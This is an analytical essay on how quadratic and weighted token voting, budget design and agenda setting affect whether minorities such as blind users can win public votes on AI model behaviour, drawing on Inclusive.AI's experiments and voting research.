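Inclusive.AI's tokens had no use outside the vote. *Why does Quadratic Voting take square roots?*, an online note, explains that quadratic voting's designers first had voters pay real money, but this was hard to put into practice. The alternative was a fixed allowance of play money that expires when voting closes. People then have no reason to keep any, so everyone spends the same total. The price of a vote still affects how they divide their tokens, but not whether they spend them at all. The argument that a quadratic price leads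 to efficient decisions, which the next section takes up, assumes that voters also weigh whether a decision is worth spending on.

### How strategic voters fill in the ballot

So far we have assumed that everyone votes honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that with three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences, unless the rule lets one person decide or leaves the outcome partly to chance. How they would misstate them depends on the rule.

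Under **one-person-one-vote**, a strategic voter picks the better of the two options that seem able to win. If three of the six prefer B and three prefer C, C's supporters do best by switching to B, because otherwise A wins with four votes. *Plurality* describes this as choosing the lesser of two evils.

Under instant runoff, supporters of a weak option can usually rank it first without harm, since their ballots count for their next choice once it is eliminated. But ranking a stronger favorite first can eliminate a compromise that those voters prefer to the eventual winner. Suppose four people rank the options A, B, C, another four rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. B is eliminated first, and C beats A by 6 to 4. If A's supporters had ranked B first, B would have won instead of C, their last choice.

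**Borda count.** The usual way to manipulate a Borda count is to rank the strongest rival last, whatever its merits. In the earlier case where B's supporters see A as their second choice, A and B tie with 14 points if A's supporters split evenly over who comes second. If A's supporters all put C second, A wins by 14 to 12. B's supporters can respond by moving A to last place, which gives B 12 points, C 10 and A 8, so C comes close to winning even though nobody gave it a token.

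Under weighted voting, every token has the same effect, so the best option for a voter's first token is also the best for the hundredth. A strategic voter therefore puts all their tokens on whichever of the two leading options they prefer. If everyone does this with equal budgets, the result is the same as under one-person-one-vote. In the original example, B's supporters would stop giving tokens to C, and B would beat A by 600 to 400.

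Under quadratic voting, each further vote for an option takes more tokens than the last, so even a strategic voter may benefit from spreading tokens across options. Let g be the value to the voter of one more vote for an option, taking into account the chance that it changes the result. The voter does best by giving each option votes in proportion to its g, which takes tokens in proportion to g². Options with a negative g get nothing.

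Take one of the six, who likes C two thirds as much as B and sees no value in A. Suppose any two options are equally likely to be tied for first place. A vote for B could lift B past A, a gain of 1, or past C, a gain of ⅓, so its g is 4/3. A vote for C could lift C past A, a gain of ⅔, or past B, a loss of ⅓, so its g is ⅓. The voter should therefore cast four times as many votes for B as for C, which means putting 94 tokens on B and 6 on C instead of the honest 60 and 40. If C has no chance of winning, all 100 should go to B.

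In both versions of the example, A wins only if the majority votes honestly. If B's supporters see that only A and B can win, they put everything on B, and B wins by 600 to 400 under weighted voting and by 60 to 40 under quadratic voting. On a single ballot, a minority can therefore count on either rule for protection only if other people don't vote tactically.

Inclusive.AI's participants do not seem to have voted that way. In the Global South round's weighted arm with an equal budget, participants gave the most popular option an average of 32% of their tokens, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone had put all their tokens on one option, the standard deviation would have been about 47. But they had little reason to vote tactically, since the vote was not binding and the options were mostly compatible. People who stood to lose something important might have voted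 differently.

### Matching the rule to the decision

Because the options were mostly compatible, the team could also have used a rule that allows several of them to pass. Under approval voting, people select every option they support, and Snapshot applies their full voting power to each one. Organizers could then adopt every option that more than half of the voters support. Approval voting doesn't measure how strongly people feel, but it lets them support one acceptable change without giving up another.

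Research on other votes suggests that the best rule depends on what is at stake. Ballandies and colleagues describe a field study by Hausladen and colleagues that compared majority voting, approval voting, range voting (scoring each option) and a version of the Borda count (ranking the options). People found simple majority voting most legitimate when little was at stake and opinion was not polarized. They preferred scoring or ranking when the stakes were high and opinion was divided, especially if they had clear preferences.

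In a laboratory study by Yang and colleagues, which Ballandies and colleagues also describe, participants decided how to divide a budget. The counting rule affected their sense of fairness more than the ballot format did. The usual method funds the most popular projects first, while a proportional rule spreads the money more evenly across groups of voters. Participants trusted the proportional rule more, provided they got a short explanation of it. Such a rule is an option for budgets because several groups can each get something, but no counting rule can divide the result between two sides when only one model behavior can win, as in the dispute over describing faces.

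## Testing whether strength of feeling protects a minority

In 1956, the political scientist Robert Dahl described what he called the problem of intensity. A minority should be able to prevail over a majority, but only if the minority cares a great deal and the majority hardly cares. According to Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Dahl saw no realistic way to arrange this, partly because how strongly people feel is so hard to observe.

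A voting rule can therefore go wrong in two ways. The minority may lose when it has far more at stake, or win when it doesn't. The inventors of quadratic voting argue mathematically that their rule avoids both mistakes. Their argument holds fairly well when people pay for their votes, but Inclusive.AI gave out free tokens, and most of the argument doesn't hold in that case.

### Why the cost is quadratic

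The argument comes from the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl. Suppose a group is choosing between two options and each person can buy as many votes as they like. Let u be the amount a voter would pay to get their way, and p the chance that one more vote changes the result. Buying v votes then has an expected benefit of p × u × v and costs v².

The voter should keep buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth. Each vote is worth pu, and the cost of another vote when the voter already has v is about 2v, so the voter stops when

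pu = 2v, or v = pu/2.

Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, each side's vote total is p/2 times its members' combined stakes, so the side with more at stake wins.

Other prices do not make votes proportional to strength of feeling. If v votes cost v to the power a, people buy votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(a − 1). With a cubic price, someone who cares 100 times as much buys only ten times as many votes. As a grows, everyone moves towards buying the same number of votes, as in one-person-one-vote. As a falls towards 1, slightly stronger feelings lead to vastly more votes, until the person who cares most decides everything. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting: How Mechanism Design Can Radicalize Democracy*, proved that only a quadratic price always makes the side with more at stake win.

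In the invented vote on Be My Eyes, each of the ten blind voters had 20 times as much at stake as each of the 90 sighted voters. If the sighted voters bought one vote each, the blind voters would buy 20 each and win by 200 to 90. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, proposed charging for votes in dollars, then sharing the money equally among all the voters. At quadratic prices, each blind voter would pay $400 and each sighted voter $1. Everyone would get $40.90 back, so each sighted voter would lose the vote but gain $39.90.

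Posner and Weyl, who had founded a company to sell quadratic voting, applied the idea to Proposition 8, the ban on same-sex marriage that California voters passed by 52% to 48% in 2008. They assumed that most supporters and opponents cared equally and canceled out. That left two groups: about 4% of voters, who were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender and would pay an average of $20,000 to stop the ban, and 8% who would pay $6,000 to pass it. If each vote had a one in 1,000 chance of changing the result, people in the first group would each buy ten votes, those in the second would each buy three, and the ban would fail. Posner and Weyl based the stakes on rough guesses, such as what couples spend on weddings, so the example illustrates how the rule works but is not evidence that it would have stopped the ban.

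### What the argument assumes

Voters have to give up something they could use elsewhere, or they have no reason to hold back on a decision that hardly matters to them. Charging money would give them a reason, but it would give rich people more influence, since they can pay more for the same strength of feeling. In their 2018 paper, Lalley and Weyl instead give everyone "voice credits" to spend over many decisions, none of them very important on its own. People can save credits for later, so a credit has value as a dollar does. Lalley and Weyl also assume that society considers the initial distribution of credits fair.

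Voters also have to agree on the chance that another vote will change the result. Posner and Weyl explain why they may not agree in a small group. A voter with unusually strong views knows they are an outlier and may think a tie is less likely than other voters do. That voter then buys too few votes for how much they care, which favors the majority.

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Lalley and Weyl admit that this assumption is never exactly true when everyone votes strategically. They prove that it is nearly true for most voters in a large electorate, and that the losses from bad decisions shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows. The exception is an occasional extremist on the losing side who buys enough votes to overturn a result everyone else thought was safe. The chance that the electorate includes such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size.

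Posner and Weyl cite simulations in which a few dozen voters were almost always enough for a good decision. Each condition in Inclusive.AI's image-bias experiment had 18 to 27 people, so the small number of voters alone might not have been a serious problem.

Finally, people have to decide separately how many votes to buy. Two people who buy five votes each pay 50 in total, while one person who buys ten pays 100, so groups can gain by coordinating.

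Lalley and Weyl report that people in laboratory experiments bought votes roughly in proportion to what they had at stake, but advise against using quadratic voting in politics or corporate governance without more experiments at a smaller scale.

### What changes when the tokens are free

With a fixed budget of free tokens, voters no longer weigh a decision against the rest of their lives. They weigh it only against the other questions on the ballot. Suppose someone has B tokens to spend on several yes-or-no questions, and getting their way is worth u₁ on the first, u₂ on the second, and so on. Casella and Sanchez derive the best way to divide the tokens, using a model Weyl suggested to them. If another vote is equally likely to matter on every question, the number of votes to cast on question k is

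√B × uₖ / √(u₁² + u₂² + …).

A person's votes are still proportional to how much they care about each question, but dividing by the second square root removes any difference between people in how much they care overall. Suppose a blind voter values face descriptions at 100 and another question at 10, while a sighted voter values them at 1 and 0.1. With 100 tokens each, they cast identical ballots, with about ten votes on face descriptions and one on the other question, even though the blind voter has 100 times as much at stake.

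If there is only one yes-or-no question, everyone gets √B votes, however much they care. The blind voters lose by 90 to 10, and Proposition 8 passes by 52 to 48, just as under one-person-one-vote. Inclusive.AI's single question had four options, so participants could show which options they preferred, but not whether the question mattered more to them than to others.

A fixed budget also disadvantages people with many serious concerns. Someone who splits 100 tokens equally among four serious concerns gets five votes on each, while someone who spends all 100 on one minor complaint gets ten votes on it. The quadratic rule reduces this disadvantage, since under weighted voting they would get 25 and 100 votes.

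Casella and Sanchez point out that the rule still leads to the best overall decisions if everyone has about the same amount at stake across the whole ballot, or if organizers treat them as if they do. Treating stakes as equal is reasonable when a town votes on many unrelated matters, but it is harder to justify for a ballot about how AI describes images, because blind people probably have more at stake on the ballot as a whole.

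Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, are more optimistic. They cite earlier research showing that people pay less for votes as the electorate grows, and conclude that the results for paid votes carry over to a fixed budget in a large enough group. That conclusion doesn't follow when leftover tokens are worthless, as they are in their model, because anyone with even a slight preference has no reason to save any.

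They also prove that quadratic voting is "majority safe", meaning that an option can lose even if at least half of the voters rank it first. This shows that a minority can win, but not that it wins when it has more at stake. Weighted voting has the same property, since a minority of four beat a majority of six in the earlier ten-voter example.

### How much the majority has to hold back

A ballot with several questions gives an affected minority a better chance, because other people may spend their tokens elsewhere. Suppose every voter has 100 tokens and each member of the minority spends all 100 on the question that affects them most. The table shows how low each other voter's spending against the minority must be for the minority to win.

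| Minority's share of voters | Quadratic voting | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | less than 1.2 tokens | less than 11 tokens |
| 20% | less than 6.3 tokens | less than 25 tokens |
| 30% | less than 18 tokens | less than 43 tokens |
| 40% | less than 44 tokens | less than 67 tokens |

The ten blind voters could win a two-question ballot under quadratic voting only if the sighted voters cared roughly nine times as much about the other question as about blurring faces. Each sighted voter would then put just over one token on blurring.

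Weighted voting makes it easier for the minority to win, especially if people vote strategically. Under weighted voting, people who think every question is equally close do best by putting all their tokens on their top concern. If the sighted voters care most about another question, they spend no tokens on blurring, and the blind voters win. However, one sighted person with a strange obsession could win in the same way. With 100 tokens, that person could outvote 90 people who spent one token each, whereas under quadratic voting they would lose by 90 votes to 10.

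With equal budgets, the quadratic rule therefore does more to stop a small group from winning too easily than to help it win. The minority benefits instead from having other questions on the ballot that the majority cares about more.

### Four propositions in California

Casella and Sanchez ran one of the few studies to count how often minorities win. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked them about four propositions that campaigners hoped to put on the November ballot. The propositions would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, required police to report undocumented immigrants, made teachers wait longer for tenure, and required a public vote on large infrastructure projects.

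Participants first voted for or against each proposition, which gave the result under ordinary majority voting. They then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was to them. Finally, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two voting rules:

- **Storable votes.** Each person got one bonus vote to add to their ordinary vote on any proposition.
- **Simplified quadratic voting.** Each person could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2, with no more than one vote on each proposition.

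The second rule roughly matches a budget of four tokens, since the square root of 4 is 2. To give people a reason to take the vote seriously, the researchers promised that for each proposition that passed, they would give $250 to an organization supporting it.

Neither rule changed any of the results. The immigration proposition came closest to a different result. In the quadratic sample, it lost by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

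A single election says little about how a rule usually performs, so Casella and Sanchez created 10,000 simulated electorates from each sample by drawing participants at random, with repeats allowed. They also tried four assumptions about how people would vote, from copying their actual choices to following the theory. To judge the results, they gave each rule a score, from 0% for deciding at random to 100% for always favoring the side with more importance points. These are the averages across the four assumptions:

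| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations where a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% |
| Score under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Score under the new rule | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority win where the overall result was worse than under majority voting | 11% | 31% |

Both rules let minorities win fairly often and improved the overall result on average, although the differences in scores were not statistically significant. But when a minority won under quadratic voting, the overall result was worse almost a third of the time, and 36% of the time with people's actual choices. Majority voting already did very well in that sample, so there was little left to improve.

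The columns show data from different people, so they are not a fair comparison of the two rules. When the researchers combined the samples, minorities won at least once in 34% of simulations under quadratic voting and 18% under storable votes. In those cases, the overall result was worse 13% of the time under quadratic voting and 14% under storable votes.

Participants also concentrated their votes more than the theory recommended. Forty percent cast a single heavy vote, although this was the best choice for only 24%. On the quadratic sample, Casella and Sanchez tested a remedy in which everyone also casts an ordinary vote on each proposition. This reduced the share of simulations with a minority win from 30% to 19%, but also reduced the share of those with a worse overall result from 31% to 18%.

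The study provides little evidence about a group as small as the ten blind voters. Casella and Sanchez deliberately chose propositions that were unlikely to produce a landslide. Most of the potential for minority wins was in immigration and bilingual education, and on immigration the minority was nearly half of the voters. Even if all its members use their bonus vote on the same proposition and nobody else does, a minority needs more than a third of the voters to win, so a group of 10% could never have won.

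Everyone had 100 importance points, so the researchers could compare how people ranked the four propositions but not how much each person had at stake. Tokens have the same limitation. The researchers also did not identify which participants belonged to affected groups, such as immigrants or teachers, so the results cannot show whether those groups won more often.

### Other votes where minorities might win

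In *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010) used a similar method for the 2006 student elections at Columbia University. They asked voters to rank the contests by importance and say where they would use a hypothetical bonus vote. In their simulations, a minority with particularly intense preferences won at least one contest 15–30% of the time. These minorities, too, were the losing side in each contest.

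A group that loses on every issue is closer to an affected minority. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, argue that storable votes are especially promising for such groups, because they can save their votes for the issues that matter most to them. They also argue that this need not make overall results worse.

More recent evidence comes from Aarau, a Swiss city that let residents divide 50,000 francs among local projects in 2023. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, reports that 1,703 people voted on 33 projects. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects, and the city counted them using the "method of equal shares", which gives every voter control over an equal part of the money. This method funded more projects and represented the different parts of the city better than funding the most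 popular projects first.

The Aarau researchers could check whether a particular area benefited from the vote, because where people live does not depend on how strongly they feel. An organizer could likewise check whether blind users benefited. But Aarau used neither a quadratic rule nor a single-winner vote, and its smaller groups benefited because the city could fund several projects at once.

### Being affected and feeling strongly

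Posner and Weyl argue that people usually care more about things that affect their daily lives than about moral or ideological questions. A gay couple who wanted to marry probably cared more about Proposition 8 than the average supporter of the ban did. This seems right as a general tendency, and it is the best reason to expect that strength of feeling will help affected minorities.

But some people feel very strongly about decisions that hardly affect them, and others don't realize how much a decision affects them. A blind person who gets a confident but wrong description of a photo may never learn that it was wrong. If the ballot included an option to make descriptions more accurate, that person might give it no votes.

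The majority may also care as much as the minority. In the California study, supporters and opponents of the immigration proposition gave it similar numbers of points. Posner and Weyl accept that a majority should win when feelings are equally strong on both sides, and they are right if the aim is to satisfy people as much as possible overall. But someone who faces deportation may have far more to lose than someone who feels strongly about immigration, and if both give the issue a hundred importance points, the points don't show that difference.

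### When small groups win too often

As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, quadratic voting may give small groups more weight than their share of the population, and the inefficient minority wins in California show this risk is real.

However, a group's share of the population is not a good enough standard for judging its influence, because any rule that lets the 10 blind voters beat the 90 sighted ones gives them more influence than their numbers would. Such a win is a problem only if the group has too little at stake to justify it, and the organizer can't tell from the tokens whether that is the case.

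Posner and Weyl answer that the rising cost of each extra vote keeps small groups in check. To beat 90 people who cast one vote each, a lone voter would need 91 votes, which cost 8,281 tokens and are out of reach if everyone has a budget of 100. But ten people could outvote the 90 by casting ten votes each, even if they had little at stake.

### Interests that need a right or a veto

Some interests may be too important to depend on how other people spend their tokens. Posner and Weyl concede that a minority can still lose under quadratic voting if it is too small or too poor, but they doubt that rights are a reliable alternative. They think courts protect a minority only if it has had enough political support to influence who becomes a judge. They still see a role for courts in enforcing the voting rules. They note that quadratic voting would not have helped Black people in the American South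 under segregation, because Black people there could not vote at all.

A voting rule can include a veto, though this may not help a very small group. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a rule under which each person votes against their least preferred option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. If there are m options, a group that makes up more than 1/m of the voters can always block its least preferred one. On a four-option ballot like Inclusive.AI's, the group would need to be more than a quarter of the voters. The ten blind voters would need a ballot with more than ten options. According to the paper, the rule can also reject an option that most voters consider the best.

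Organizers could instead give a veto or extra weight to a named group, whatever its size. *Plurality* compares this with federal systems and with countries that guarantee power to particular religious or ethnic groups, and warns in its chapter on voting that such arrangements tend to be rigid and can entrench old divisions. For AI models, the list of protected groups could easily leave out people harmed by a new feature.

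A guarantee might be simpler for face descriptions. The company could promise blind users that they will always get a basic description of a face, without the person's name, and let the public vote on the details. Someone would still have to weigh this against the privacy of the people in the photographs, but blind users' access would no longer depend on whether 90 other people preferred to spend their tokens elsewhere.

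### A test for minority protection

An organizer can test directly whether a voting rule protects a minority, but has to name the group before the vote, using facts about who would bear the consequences. If the organizer instead calls the losing side the minority after the vote, the test will measure only how often close results change.

Suppose an organizer recruits 80 blind and 320 sighted people to vote on ten questions about image descriptions. Blind people should have much more at stake than sighted people on five of the questions, such as whether the model describes faces, and about as much at stake on the other five, such as the default length of a social media caption. Without the second set, a rule that gave blind voters more power on every question would look like a success.

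The organizer should check these stakes separately from the vote. Before seeing any tokens, participants could all answer the same practical questions about how often they use a feature, what they would do without it, and what happened the last time it failed. People who don't know how participants voted could then rate the answers. The organizer could also ask participants how much they would pay, but rich people would give higher figures.

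A quadratic survey gives everyone the same budget to spend on the issues that matter to them, so it can't show that one person has more at stake than another. It is better suited to identifying each person's main concerns. The pilot study *Does QVSR Improve Policy RLE* cites research in which quadratic surveys did this better than ordinary rating scales.

Next, everyone casts an ordinary vote on all ten questions, which provides the one-person-one-vote baseline that Inclusive.AI lacked. The organizer then randomly assigns half of each group to quadratic voting and half to weighted voting, and gives each person 100 tokens to spend across the whole ballot. People need to know which rule applies to them because it affects how they should divide their tokens.

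Ten results under each rule are too few to show a reliable difference. As in the California study, the organizer could create thousands of simulated electorates from the ballots, keeping blind voters at 20% of each. These would show how much the results depend on who happened to be in the sample, but they could not correct for recruiting an unrepresentative group.

The main result is how often the option most blind voters prefer wins on questions where most sighted voters prefer something else. Suppose that under one-person-one-vote it wins 10% of the time, both on high-stakes questions and on those where blind voters have no special stake. Suppose also that quadratic voting raises this to 40% on the high-stakes questions and 15% on the others, while weighted voting raises it to 60% and 50%. Weighted voting would then give blind voters more wins, but nearly as many where they had no special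 stake. Quadratic voting would protect them less often, but its win rate would differ much more between the two kinds of question.

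## Setting the token budget

Organizers of a token vote have to decide how many tokens each person gets, how many questions those tokens cover, whether people can save them for later, and whether some groups get more. These choices affect minorities at least as much as the counting rule does. When everyone has the same budget for a single yes-or-no question, a united minority loses to a united majority under both weighted and quadratic voting.

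### The size of the budget

Giving everyone ten times as many tokens doesn't change who wins, because every total grows by the same factor, which is ten under weighted voting and the square root of ten under quadratic voting. The budget can change the result only if some people get more tokens than others.

The size of the budget matters if people can cast only whole votes. Under quadratic voting, someone with 4 tokens could cast two votes for one option or one vote each for up to four options, but couldn't give one option twice as many votes as another. A fifth token would make that possible, since two votes take 4 tokens and one takes 1. Larger budgets allow finer distinctions. Inclusive.AI avoided this problem because participants entered tokens and Snapshot took the square roots, keeping any fractional votes.

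### The 20/80 budget

Suppose 100 people share 10,000 tokens. With an equal budget, each gets 100. With a 20/80 budget, twenty early adopters share 8,000 tokens and hold 400 each, while the other 80 people share 2,000 and hold 25 each. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, the votes are as follows:

| | Weighted voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Each early adopter | 400 votes | 20 votes |
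| Each other person | 25 votes | 5 votes |
| All 20 early adopters | 8,000 votes (80%) | 400 votes (50%) |
| All 80 others | 2,000 votes (20%) | 400 votes (50%) |
| Fewest people who can outvote everyone else | 13 | 21 |

Quadratic voting cuts an early adopter's advantage over another person from 16:1 to 4:1. The early adopters can no longer win by themselves, though they need only one ally. If everyone had the same budget, it would take 51 people to outvote the rest under either rule.

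The exact tie between the two groups is a coincidence. If n people share T tokens equally and each backs one option, they cast n × √(T/n) = √(nT) quadratic votes. That gives √(20 × 8,000) = 400 for the early adopters and √(80 × 2,000) = 400 for the others. If the early adopters held 90% of the tokens instead, they would have 60% of the quadratic votes.

The tie also depends on everyone voting. If only half of the 80 took part, they would cast 200 votes, and the early adopters would have two thirds of the total.

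Unequal budgets also make it harder to tell how strongly people feel. An early adopter who puts 25 tokens, a sixteenth of their budget, on a second choice gives it as much weight as another person can give their first choice by spending all 25 of theirs. This is true under both rules, because under each one 25 tokens convert to the same number of votes whoever spends them.

Sharma and colleagues tried the 20/80 budget partly because they thought equal power might let a majority drown out minority groups. They considered unequal power especially relevant to AI features that mainly benefit an underserved group, such as tools for people with visual impairments. But everyone in the blind users round was blind, so the experiment gave some blind people more power than others rather than giving blind people more power than sighted people.

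When they describe the four conditions, Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they chose the early adopters. The two 20/80 conditions in that round had 19 and 18 people, so about four people in each held most of the tokens. The design can show how people react to unequal power, but not what happens when the people most affected by a decision get more power.

### Token concentration in DAOs

The 20/80 budget distributes tokens more equally than real DAOs do. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person holds nearly everything. The 20/80 budget has a Gini coefficient of 0.6 for tokens, and quadratic voting reduces it to 0.3 for votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports coefficients above 0.99 for token holdings in four large DAOs (Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap).

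Many DAO members delegate their votes to a representative, which can concentrate power further. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 52 DAOs with data on delegates. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated voting power, and the ten largest controlled about 98%. In about two thirds of the DAOs where the researchers could check the quorum (the minimum number of votes for a valid decision), a delegate could meet it alone. The researchers caution that this does not show that anyone has taken control.

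In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) trace the concentration to how DAOs first distribute tokens. Founders usually set some aside for contributors and investors. Giveaways to users favor those who joined early, and people who invest more typically get more. Large holders can then use their votes for their own benefit. In 2024, a trader known as Humpy gathered enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal that sent 30% of the DAO's reserves to a vault under the trader's control.

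A hypothetical DAO with 1,000 voters shows what a quadratic rule might do. The largest holder has 42% of the tokens, the next nine share 56% equally, and the other 990 share the remaining 2% equally. Each voter backs a single option. The top ten have 98% of the votes under weighted voting and 39% under quadratic voting. But if only a tenth of the small holders vote, the top ten's quadratic share rises to 87%. Low turnout is common, and Balietti and colleagues cite a study that found an average participation rate of 6.3%.

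The square root has this effect only if each person has one account. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concave is the New Linear* that large holders can get around it by splitting their tokens across many accounts.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) reviews a proposal to use quadratic voting in delegated proof of stake, where token holders elect a blockchain's operators. The proposal's designers wanted to spread power and encourage small holders to take part. They supported it with a game-theory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of real DAOs before and after they adopted a quadratic rule.

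Inclusive.AI has an advantage over these DAOs because it gives its tokens away and can give everyone the same number. An equal budget removes the inequality that the square root is supposed to correct. A quadratic rule can then help a minority only if people divide their tokens differently.

### How many questions the tokens cover

Suppose ten voters have 100 tokens each to spend on k yes-or-no questions. Three of them care about only one question and put all their tokens on it. The other seven oppose them on that question but care equally about all k, so each of them puts 100/k tokens on every question.

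Under quadratic voting, the three cast 3 × √100 = 30 votes, and the seven cast 7 × √(100/k) = 70/√k votes. The three win if

30 > 70/√k, or k > (7/3)² ≈ 5.4.

They therefore need at least six questions on the ballot. With six, they win by 30 votes to 28.6. Under weighted voting, they have 300 votes against 700/k, so they win if k is greater than 7/3, which means they need at least three questions.

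In general, a minority of m voters facing a majority of M needs more than (M/m)² questions under quadratic voting and more than M/m under weighted voting. The token budget affects these thresholds only through rounding. With 100 tokens each and whole votes only, each of the seven could cast four votes on each of five questions, and the three would win by 30 to 28 unless the seven used their leftover tokens to buy extra votes. With 10,000 tokens each, the seven would win by 308 to 300.

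| Minority's share of voters | Questions needed under quadratic voting | Questions needed under weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 10 |
| 20% | 17 | 5 |
| 30% | 6 | 3 |
| 40% | 3 | 2 |

With only one question, the minority never wins this way, and Inclusive.AI put just one proposal, "Update Current AI Model", to each group.

The table covers the hardest case, in which everyone outside the minority opposes it. If two of the seven instead side with the three, they cancel out two of the five remaining opponents, leaving a net opposition of three people, each with 100/k tokens on the question. The minority then needs only two questions under either rule.

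The minority's position gets worse if it has several serious concerns. If the three divide their tokens equally between two questions, they need a ballot of 11 questions to win both under quadratic voting, or five under weighted voting. Blind users are likely to face this problem because they may depend on an AI system to read labels and recognize objects as well as to describe faces.

### Bundling and padding the agenda

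A minority therefore benefits from a ballot that combines the question it cares about with unrelated ones. If a ballot had ten questions about image descriptions, blind voters would spread their tokens across them, while sighted voters, who have to spend their free tokens somewhere, could still outvote them on each. Blind voters would do better with one question on face descriptions alongside questions on, say, medical advice, political bias and children's accounts, where other people have strong views.

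With more questions on the ballot, people have to learn about all of them or vote on some without knowing much. Inclusive.AI's participants spent about an hour on a single question, including the chat and discussion. Six questions might be manageable over several sessions, but 82 would not be, so bundling cannot realistically help the ten blind voters win if all 90 sighted voters oppose them and care equally about everything on the ballot.

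The three voters in the example also give up any say on the other five questions. *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) discusses a budget that avoids this by giving each voter a single bonus vote on top of their ordinary votes, as in the California study. But the three would then have only six votes on their question, and the seven would win with their ordinary votes alone.

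Whoever sets the agenda can also change the result by adding questions. Suppose there are five questions and the three are about to lose by 30 votes to 31.3. An organizer who sympathizes with them could add a sixth question that the seven care about as much as the other five, and the three would win. Adding a question that nobody cares about would not work, because nobody would spend tokens on it.

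Padding the ballot can also hurt a minority. Once there are six questions, an organizer could add a seventh that threatens the three voters as much as the first does. If the three divide their tokens equally between those two questions, they have 21 votes on each against the other seven voters' 26, and lose both. They can still win one by putting all their tokens on it. A company that wanted to remove a feature could therefore weaken the feature's defenders by proposing to remove another one they rely on.

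Madhwal and colleagues treat control over the agenda as a form of authority separate from voting. Organizers of an AI vote could limit padding by choosing the questions from a public list under rules set in advance, and by letting each affected group object before the list becomes final. They would also have to bar new questions once people have revealed how they plan to spend their tokens.

### Saving tokens for later votes

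Another way to spread a budget over several questions is to hold regular votes and let people keep unspent tokens. Someone who cares little about one question then has a reason to save tokens for later ones.

Suppose there is one question a month and everyone gets 100 new tokens each time. The seven spend theirs every month, while the three save up for the question they care about. Under quadratic voting, the three cast 30√t votes against 70 after saving for t months, so they need six months of tokens to win. Under weighted voting, they need three. These numbers are the same as for a ballot with several questions, because the three again give up their say on everything else. The ten blind voters would need 82 months of tokens, almost seven years, to beat 90 sighted voters who spent all their tokens each month. Under weighted voting, they would need ten months.

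The minority of three gains nothing if the majority of seven saves at the same rate and spends its savings on the same question. Saving helps a minority only if the majority keeps spending on other questions it cares about more.

Spending is also harder to plan when tokens carry over between votes than when one ballot has all the questions, because voters don't know what will come up. When Be My Eyes began blocking images with faces, someone who had just joined would have had no saved tokens to use. An organizer could also hold a contentious vote right after the minority had spent its tokens on something else.

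Long-standing members would build up an advantage similar to the early adopters' under the 20/80 budget. After 16 months, someone who had saved everything would have 16 times as many tokens as a new member. A limit on savings would prevent this, but one of less than six months' tokens would also stop the three from ever beating the seven under quadratic voting.

DAOs have rewarded patience differently, through conviction voting, in which voting power grows the longer people hold their tokens. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, this encourages long-term commitment but prevents quick changes of direction. It would suit a lasting disagreement about how a model should behave better than an urgent complaint about a feature that has just disappeared.

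### Extra tokens for affected groups

In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues propose the more direct remedy of giving underrepresented groups "specific voting power" depending on the proposal. They use Be My Eyes as their example but do not say how much extra power blind users should have.

In the invented vote, the 90 sighted voters have 100 tokens each and cast 900 quadratic votes for blurring. To outvote them, the ten blind voters would need more than 90 votes each, which takes more than 8,100 tokens per person, or 81 times the normal budget. Under weighted voting, they would need more than 900 tokens each, or nine times the normal budget. Quadratic voting requires more because the square root that limits the power of large token holders also reduces the value of extra tokens given to a minority.

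When both sides are united on a single question, extra tokens matter only if they change the winner. With 8,000 tokens each, the blind voters would lose by 894 votes to 900. With 8,200, they would win by 906 to 900, so the organizer would in effect choose the winner by setting the budget.

Extra tokens have a more gradual effect on a ballot with several questions. A minority whose members each get r times the normal budget wins under quadratic voting when r × k is greater than (M/m)². Doubling the three voters' tokens would reduce the number of questions they need from six to three. Giving the ten blind voters nine times the normal budget would reduce the number they need from 82 to ten.

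The best argument for giving blind people extra tokens is that a larger budget could reflect how much more they have at stake overall, which an equal budget does not show. Extra tokens also leave blind voters free to decide what they want, and these voters may disagree among themselves about privacy or how detailed a description should be.

Affected people may also know more about what a change would do. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (November 2025) presents a model in which quadratic voting beats linear voting when everyone has complete information, but can do worse otherwise. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so well-informed voters may not buy enough for the result to reflect what they know. This applies to questions where people want the same thing but are unsure how to get it, such as which version of a tool gives more accurate descriptions. Blind users who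 rely on the tool every day might deserve more weight on that question. The argument is less relevant to the dispute over faces, where blind users and the people in the photographs want different things.

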